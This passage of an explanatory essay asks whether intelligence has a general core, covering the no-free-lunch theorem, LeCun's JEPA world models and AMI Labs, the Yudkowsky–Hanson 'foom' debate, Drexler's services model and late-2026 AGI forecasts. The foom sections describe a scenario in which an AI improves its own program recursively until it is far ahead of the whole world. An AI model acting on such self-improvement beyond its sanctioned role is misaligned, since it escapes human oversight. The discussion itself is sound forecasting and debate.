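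### The "no free lunch" theorem

LeCun told Manyika that a completely general intelligence is impossible for the reason given by the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. If every possible way of sorting a set of inputs into two classes is given equal weight, every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on examples it has not seen.

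An example with three inputs shows why. Suppose an island has red, blue and white berries, and each kind is either safe or poisonous. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible islands. If a visitor learns that the red and blue berries are safe, two possibilities remain, one where the white berries are safe and one where they are poisonous.

| | Red | Blue | White | Visitor who guesses "white is safe" | Visitor who guesses "white is poisonous" |
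|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island A | safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| Island B | safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| Average accuracy | | | | 50% | 50% |

Any other finding about the red and blue berries would also leave two islands that differ only in the white ones. So no rule for guessing the third label from the first two is right more than 50% of the time across all eight islands. The same holds for any number of inputs, because half of the remaining possibilities always give an unseen input one label and half give it the other. On average across all possibilities, a learner that predicts the opposite of what its patterns suggest is therefore as accurate on unseen inputs as one that follows them.

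This result depends entirely on the equal weights. If the berries on an island tend to be alike, and island A is nine times as likely as island B, the visitor who guesses "safe" will be right 90% of the time. Giving all eight islands equal weight is the same as choosing every label by coin toss, so the labels already seen contain no information about the others.

Goldblum and colleagues reply that compression proves real data do not look like coin tosses. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of many real data sets to well below the size that random labels would need, whereas fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more. If most real problems have simple patterns, a learner that prefers simple patterns can do well on many of them. Solomonoff built the same preference into his theory of prediction.

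Goldblum and colleagues tested this on networks designed to recognise pictures. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, turned each number in a row into a pixel, and trained the networks on the results. The pixels formed no picture, since neighbouring columns of a table may be unrelated, but the researchers could still prove that the networks would do much better than chance on new rows. They also found that GPT-3 is biased towards simple number sequences, that larger versions are more strongly biased, and that even untrained language models with random parameters have some of this bias.

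These experiments show that one bias can be useful for very different tasks, although a method designed for tables might still beat a picture network on tables. The theorem doesn't support specialists either, because a specialist also averages 50% over all possible labellings. It shows that every learner needs assumptions. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether the same assumptions suit language, vision and proteins, and networks of nearly the same design have learned all three. LeCun says that any system can learn "only a small number of tasks" efficiently, but a set of tasks can be tiny compared with 2^(10^30) and still include everything people care about.

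### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument for specialising is that resources are finite. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it at those. They see the same pattern in animals adapted to a particular habitat and in companies that survive competition. Their main example from AI is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and owes much of its accuracy to a design specific to that task. They conclude that people should use different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

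This argument works only if the tasks have little in common. Suppose there are 100 tasks and each takes 10 units of training to learn, so that 100 specialists need 1,000 units. If 8 of the 10 units go on something that all the tasks require, such as learning to read, a single system can learn all 100 with 8 + 100 × 2 = 208 units. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another, but point out that training on one task can also worsen performance on another. Language models are the best evidence that the help can outweigh the damage, since companies now use a single model for law, programming and mathematics.

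Goldfeder and colleagues note that many large models send each piece of text to a few specialised groups of parameters, and so are less uniform than they look. They also allow that a single system might match a specialised protein-folding model if it developed a specialised part of its own. That makes their prediction hard to test, because if one model eventually excels at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry, they can say it contains two specialists.

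They do not reject Sutton's bitter lesson. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein model, but think it will still be worth training that model mainly on proteins.

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) as its goal. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills. They think a good definition must describe something achievable, be consistent, and allow researchers to measure progress. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an endless list of jobs. Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they consider it inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

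To measure how quickly a system learns, as SAI requires, researchers still have to choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Speed alone also favours a system that has already practised something similar, which is why Chollet's formula takes prior knowledge into account. The proposal drops the word "general" but keeps a goal at least as ambitious, since a machine that can learn to beat people at anything they do would satisfy most people who want AGI.

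### A common way of learning

People can be specialised and still have a core of intelligence, because specialised skills can all come from the same way of learning. LeCun is looking for such a core in his own research. He told Manyika that good predictions depend on working out which information is useful and ignoring what cannot be predicted. He sees this as the basis of science and "at the root of intelligence". In earlier work on predicting video, he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything".

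His method starts with *self-supervised learning*, in which a program hides part of its data and learns to predict that part from the rest, so people do not have to label anything. Language models learn from text this way. A language model can give a probability for every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video.

Predicting pixels directly also gives poor results. Suppose a rolling ball is about to hit a stone and is equally likely to go left or right. A program that minimises its average squared error will predict a half-bright ball on both sides, which never happens. It will also waste computation on details such as the flicker of every blade of grass.

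LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation. A second network, the predictor, uses the representation of one frame to predict that of a later frame. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the predicted representation and the one the encoder produces from the later frame. The encoder can therefore leave out the grass and keep the position of the ball. LeCun compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using each molecule's position and speed.

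However, if the encoder gives the same numbers for every frame, the predictor will always be right without having learned anything. Researchers call this *collapse*, and they prevent it by also requiring the representations to hold as much information about the frames as possible.

A *world model* predicts the next state from the present state and an action the system might take. The system can plan by imagining different sequences of actions and choosing the one that should end closest to its goal. This is a search, like the General Problem Solver's, except that the system has learned the effects of its actions from experience. LeCun criticises Newell and Simon for overlooking the combinatorial explosion. He proposes a hierarchy of models in which the higher levels ignore more detail and predict further ahead, so a robot could plan a delivery as a few large steps before working out how to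 move its motors.

The idea of a world model goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) also reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says nobody knows whether internal models of physical reality would produce general intelligence. The term has also become vague, and LeCun himself calls it a buzzword in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026).

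LeCun is therefore searching for a kernel in the sense of a learning principle. He does not expect it to be the whole of a mind, since Goldfeder and colleagues reject a single architecture for everything and expect fast learners to combine several kinds of model. DragonGod reached a similar view, in which a common procedure produces specialised circuits.

LeCun's case against language models is weaker than his case for JEPA. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat his argument that the models' errors grow exponentially. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. If that were true, OpenAI's 62-page proof about equations in fractions could hardly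 exist. According to the French Tech Journal's news tracker, LeCun has since said that his criticisms concerned a "pure LLM", one without additions such as search.

蒋 describes better evidence for LeCun's view. In 2024, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes between two places but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had not formed an accurate map of the city. But the model learned only from taxi directions, so the result may not apply to today's much larger models.

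### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris the following month, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

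Unlike Safe Superintelligence, people at AMI publish research, and much of it concerns the weak points of JEPA. The French Tech Journal lists several results from 2026. LeWorldModel learns directly from pixels and avoids collapse with only two training objectives, whereas earlier versions needed complicated tricks. LeVJEPA learns from video with a single encoder and a single objective. If these simpler versions keep working at larger sizes, they will support the idea that the mechanism itself is small. H-JEPA plans at several levels of abstraction at once. But Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the theory behind JEPA but also showed that current models are brittle.

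Two results from October attracted the most attention. A robot arm that planned with a world model picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 70% of attempts, without extra training data for the task. On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which a small model represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*.

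Neither result shows that world models are overtaking language models. FutureSearch points out that the robot researchers used their own laboratory's benchmark and compared their planner with general-purpose robot models, not with the leading language models. The small-model study used its own measure to compare the internal representations of a 109-million-parameter model with those of Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model from 2024, so it does not show that the small model can do more. Picking up objects is also a narrow skill, and a robot that had to learn cooking or carpentry with the method unchanged would be a much better test of a common mechanism.

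AMI had no product to show by the autumn. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first public release is March 2028. It also gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark by 2028.

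## Yudkowsky and Hanson on what a kernel would mean for AGI

Whether intelligence has a core affects how AGI is likely to arrive. If general ability depends on a few discoveries, a project that makes the last of them might overtake everyone else within weeks. If it depends on a great deal of knowledge and thousands of small improvements, many projects should advance at a similar pace, and people would probably have years of warning before AGI.

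Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which itself hoped to build a self-improving AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, a live debate from 2011 and later summaries in more than 700 pages.

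Yudkowsky and Hanson called the sudden scenario "foom". Yudkowsky defined it as a local jump in ability that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and leaves one AI far more intelligent than anything else around. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post that checks both men's predictions about 15 years after they made them, quotes this definition.

### A few deep insights

Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times as large and the genetic difference is small, yet people have invented farming, physics and rockets, even though evolution never selected anyone for designing rockets. He concluded that most of the difference in ability comes from the human brain's design, which he called its architecture, and that a few changes to this design had improved people's abilities in nearly every subject at once.

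He thought researchers might be equally close to such a change. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important. He didn't expect hardware to be an obstacle, since he estimated that a well-designed mind as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996.

The jump would then come from feedback. An AI that was good at AI research could improve its own program, and the improved version would be better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay with that AI, because he thought AIs would have trouble exchanging what they had learned. Even if two of them had the same design and saw the same apple, their thoughts about it would be "effectively written in a different language".

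A machine based on a few insights can still be complicated, just as rockets are complicated even though a few principles of physics explain how to steer them. In 2002 Yudkowsky called intelligence the expression of a complex set of principles, so he was not looking for something like AIXI's one-line rule.

### Thousands of small ones

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. Each improvement helps the staff improve the other tools, and the company keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

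The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team use computers to get better at improving its computers. In 1968 Engelbart's group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a look at future software would have made much difference. Most tools, he wrote, need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of makers and users.

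Yudkowsky answered that human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not because they differed in recursivity, his term for how directly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability. If a tool makes a tenth of a team's work instantaneous, the other 90% takes as long as before, which limits how much the team can speed up. An AI that does all the research has no such limit. If it doubles its speed in a year and each later doubling takes the same amount of work, the next will take six months, the one after that three, and any number of doublings less than two years in total. But if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every one will take a year. The examples of chimpanzees and Engelbart provide little evidence about which case is closer to the truth for AI.

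Hanson also read the chimpanzee evidence differently. He thought people had gained a single unusual advantage, the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations, and that our power comes from what we have accumulated. He argued that the rest of us would still outcompete a group of people who were given better brains and left in a forest. Yudkowsky replied that other animals had millions of years to accumulate knowledge, but that only the architecture of the human brain made this possible.

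Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead. One of them, which he called lumpy design, connects the kernel to the way AGI arrives. A design is lumpy when its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose quality depends on 10,000 small improvements, and each company has an even chance of finding each one. About 95% of companies will find between 4,900 and 5,100, so the leader will be only slightly ahead. If quality instead depends on two insights, one company in four will have both and one in four will have neither.

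That calculation assumes companies keep their discoveries secret. Hanson's list also included leaks and shared standards, which both narrow the lead. A core of intelligence could therefore exist without giving its discoverer much advantage. For example, Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google's competitors built on it within a year or so.

### The 2013 conversation

In 2013 Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, discussed the institute's plans with three outsiders, and MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. This worried him because he thought such a system would be much harder to make safe than one designed for safety from the start. So even at MIRI, people could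 expect AGI without expecting anyone to find a core first.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, said there was "no small computational core" in the brain when discussing how it makes decisions. He argued that hardly any decision comes from a single place, so a brain is unlikely to work well 10,000 times and then suddenly do something disastrous. Yudkowsky agreed that the brain does not contain a smaller brain that makes its decisions. Steinhardt's point is compatible with a single learning procedure that operates everywhere in the cortex, which Yudkowsky called "very plausible" in the same conversation.

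Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked about a future Google system that could see as well as a person. Yudkowsky asked whether the system would work the way the brain does, because if so, he would expect the method to carry over to many other abilities. Amodei replied that nobody would know until they tried the method on other things, which deep learning researchers did over the next few years.

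### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's new Go program supported his side. It had passed the best human players after three days without learning from human games, which he took as a sign that accumulated knowledge matters less than Hanson thought. It was also simpler than earlier versions, using one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky argued that if Hanson were right, a single laboratory should not have been able to get so far ahead with so few parts.

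Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted any of this and had lost money betting against the speed of DeepMind's progress. He took that as a sign that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He accepted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

Hanson replied that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades. A program can sort any list faster than a person, and linear regression makes better predictions than people do in many fields. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool, and Hanson doubted it was anywhere near the last one needed. Engineers solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He thought the best evidence would come from the strongest systems that were also broad,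 but a Go program is extremely narrow.

A reader who leaned towards Hanson named two findings that would change their mind: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

The second has largely happened, at least for the basic method. About three years later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed in a comment on a copy of Yudkowsky's essay that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design with a great deal of computing power beat many specialised programs. But these language models also undermine half of Yudkowsky's case, because they became general by absorbing human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

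### Deep and shallow patterns

In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo said he thought GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that Hanson would not have expected such a system to exist, and that it was simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky had been arguing for. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the debate book did not find this argument, although Yudkowsky did say there that an AI able to do biological research would be able to learn many other jobs.

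Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 had the core, however. He described it as an enormous number of memorised "shallow patterns", and suspected that adding more layers to such a network would not be enough for AGI. Deep patterns, in his view, let the same brain prove theorems, make stone axes and manipulate other people. He compared them to driving, where any system that drives red cars well is at least close to being able to drive blue ones.

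Ngo expected an AI to become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring goals in the wider world. Yudkowsky allowed that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach if it had memorised enough patterns and searched deeply enough. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore count less against his view than against the view that language models could not produce anything new.

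In a second exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) returned to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Ngo had once found it fairly convincing, but now thought the human jump was partly due to a sudden cultural change that AI would not repeat. When people began to accumulate knowledge, no other species was there to teach them or to do what they could not. AI is developing among people who already do whatever it cannot, so Ngo expected its effects to be more gradual. Yudkowsky answered that if human history contained one odd threshold, the history of AI would probably contain others.

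They also disagreed about whether a system without general intelligence could do scientific research. Ngo thought it should be able to do better research than the least able tenth of people, who do have general intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that it could not, because training alone would not take a system that far without the core. He set a demanding standard for evidence, which was that a system had to make good new arguments rather than repeat ones from the internet. Hundreds of new proofs seem to meet that standard. Either systems without the core can do research, or the core developed during fairly ordinary training and did not immediately put those systems far ahead of the rest of the world.

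*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes the stronger claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it entirely. It compares this to the ability to run any computer program, which a machine gains all at once when it has the right few operations. According to the post, language models have a huge number of ready-made methods but cannot develop new ones, so they will not do useful research. The new proofs count against that prediction. The all-or-nothing claim itself is very hard to test, because the post allows for a delay between acquiring the core and benefiting from it.

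### General ability as a set of services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to have general ability without a general mind. He described AI as a growing set of services, each performing some task, together with the research and development that produces them. Anyone who needed a new ability would ask for a new service. Building AI is also made up of tasks, so services could do more and more of it, and progress could speed up greatly without any single program rewriting itself.

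For example, a hospital might use one service to read scans, another to plan operations and a third to order supplies. If it needed to translate a rare language, a development service would find the data and train a translator. The hospital as a whole could do almost any task, although no single program could.

Drexler's picture is close to Hanson's, and it places the general ability in the process that makes new services. That process might depend on a compact learning method, so his proposal is more about how people would organise AI than about whether a kernel exists. Part of it has come true. Companies develop AI through repeated cycles of research, their models use other programs, and OpenAI used many agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. But those agents were copies of one model, which could also have written a poem or planned a holiday. Drexler's hospital would probably now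 buy access to a model like that for much of the work.

### How the predictions turned out

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces ability in many subjects? | A design based on a few insights | Many tools and a great deal of knowledge | One general method and a great deal of knowledge |
| How much computing does it take? | Perhaps no more than a desktop has | A great deal | More than any computer of 2008 could supply |
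| Do advances spread between projects? | With difficulty | Easily, as designs converge | Fairly easily, despite growing secrecy |
| How far ahead is the leader? | Possibly far ahead of the whole world | Not very far | Often only weeks or months |

Yudkowsky was right that one method could cover many subjects. He was also right about Cyc, which Hanson admired for its huge store of knowledge. Yudkowsky suggested testing Cyc by replacing all its English names with random strings, and expected that it could then do very little. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc still did not learn fast and might have the wrong content or format.

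Hanson was right that knowledge would matter. He had also said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which fairly describes the deep network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. From then until 2020, the computing power used in large training runs grew roughly 65,000-fold, doubling about every six months. This growth would have been very surprising to someone who had believed Yudkowsky's estimate for a desktop computer.

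Advances spread much as Hanson expected. Most laboratories settled on the transformer, so an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text. Researchers can also connect a language model to a vision model, or average the parameters of two networks, though averaging generally works only if the networks shared the early part of their training. Commenters on the post thought these methods fell well short of letting two separately trained models exchange what they had learned.

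No project has pulled far ahead of the others. Google came close to OpenAI's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games within about a month, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have produced proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. Whether progress has been steady depends on the measure. Prediction loss falls smoothly, but the best score on those games rose from almost zero to almost perfect in six months. That rise is extremely fast by Hanson's standards, though still much slower than the foom Yudkowsky described.

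*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight lead overall, mainly for his predictions about computing power and how advances would spread. Several commenters disagreed. One thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work at all, because Hanson expected each skill to need its own engineering. Another thought Yudkowsky's mistakes, such as his low opinion of large neural networks, were easier to correct than Hanson's. Yudkowsky has said that later events fit his side of the debate better than Hanson's.

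Hanson also thought scanned human brains running on computers were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has taken up the case for gradual progress, which he revised and extended in 2018. Hanson has kept to long timescales. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his later forecast that the world economy will probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries", and then start to double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

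The debate's main prediction remains open, because the jump Yudkowsky predicted depends on AI doing the research that improves AI. Steven Byrnes, who thinks the cortex runs an undiscovered learning algorithm, still expects something like the original scenario. He believes a small group could find the algorithm and train a human-level AI on roughly one gaming graphics chip. If he is right, the large data centres and close competition of 2026 reflect how companies build language models and are a poor guide to what comes next.

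### What the turn to narrow work did

The debate also bears on whether AI lost time when it turned to narrow tasks in the 1970s and 1980s. Some people think it did, because hardly anyone was paid to look for general methods. The best evidence for this view is the long neglect of neural networks, which already had their main training method by 1986. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that if researchers had been given the transformer paper in 2008, they would have made a lot of progress with the computers they had, which would have given them a reason to buy more.

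Some general projects did receive decades of support or large budgets, including Cyc and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which both failed. More money for general AI in 1985 would probably have gone to projects like these, since most experts believed in them. The neglect of neural networks may have delayed progress by some years, but it's hard to find evidence that the delay lasted decades.

Narrow work may also have brought AGI closer by producing things it needed. ImageNet gave researchers labelled data and a way to recognise a better method. The video game market funded the graphics chips used to train the network that won the ImageNet competition, and the transformer came from work on translation. The researchers and companies involved mostly wanted to solve the immediate problem. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo observed that AI had met several of its "grand challenges",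 including chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. This suggests that success on narrow tasks is a poor sign of general intelligence, though work on them can still produce parts useful for AGI.

This explanation fits the history best, although it can't show that a field with different priorities would have taken longer. A field that wanted general learners would also have needed data, fast chips and ways to compare methods, and might have developed them earlier or later than the companies did.

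A third explanation is that priorities hardly mattered because computers were too slow. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. By that estimate, DeepMind's Chinchilla needed about 6 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2008 almost 20 years. A leading machine from the late 1990s, a thousand times slower, would have needed almost 20,000 years. Go provides similar evidence. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* estimates that the 2016 program would have ranked only slightly above its older rivals if it had run on one machine with one graphics chip.

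Computing power cannot be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo Zero became stronger than earlier versions with a simpler design and only four of Google's specialised chips. The computing power used to train Chinchilla also shows only what one method requires, and a better method might need far less. Still, if researchers could not have found a better method, large language models were impossible in the 1990s, even if researchers had wanted to build them. Computing power became less of a limit from around 2010, and narrow tasks were much of the reason for building faster chips for neural networks. The long turn away from general AI therefore probably delayed it by a few years at most.

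### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts of AGI have changed a great deal in a short time. Wiblin (2026) writes that after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, many people expected AGI soon, but in the second half of 2025 their timelines lengthened to beyond where they had started.

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the other direction. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That reasoning relies on something like a general core, or at least a general way of learning. If each subject needed its own tools and knowledge, progress in mathematics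 would be little evidence of progress in other subjects.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects it to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil had earlier expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed about whether acting independently in the world is much harder for AI than the specialised reasoning it already does well.

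Success in mathematics cannot settle that disagreement, because proofs are unusually easy to check. AI research is partly similar, since an experiment often produces a score within hours or days. The results of running a company or treating a chronic illness may take years to appear and may have many causes. If models trained mainly on problems with quick answers also become good at such work, Patel's date will look more likely. If companies have to collect new data and build new training for each kind of job, 2040 may be closer to right.
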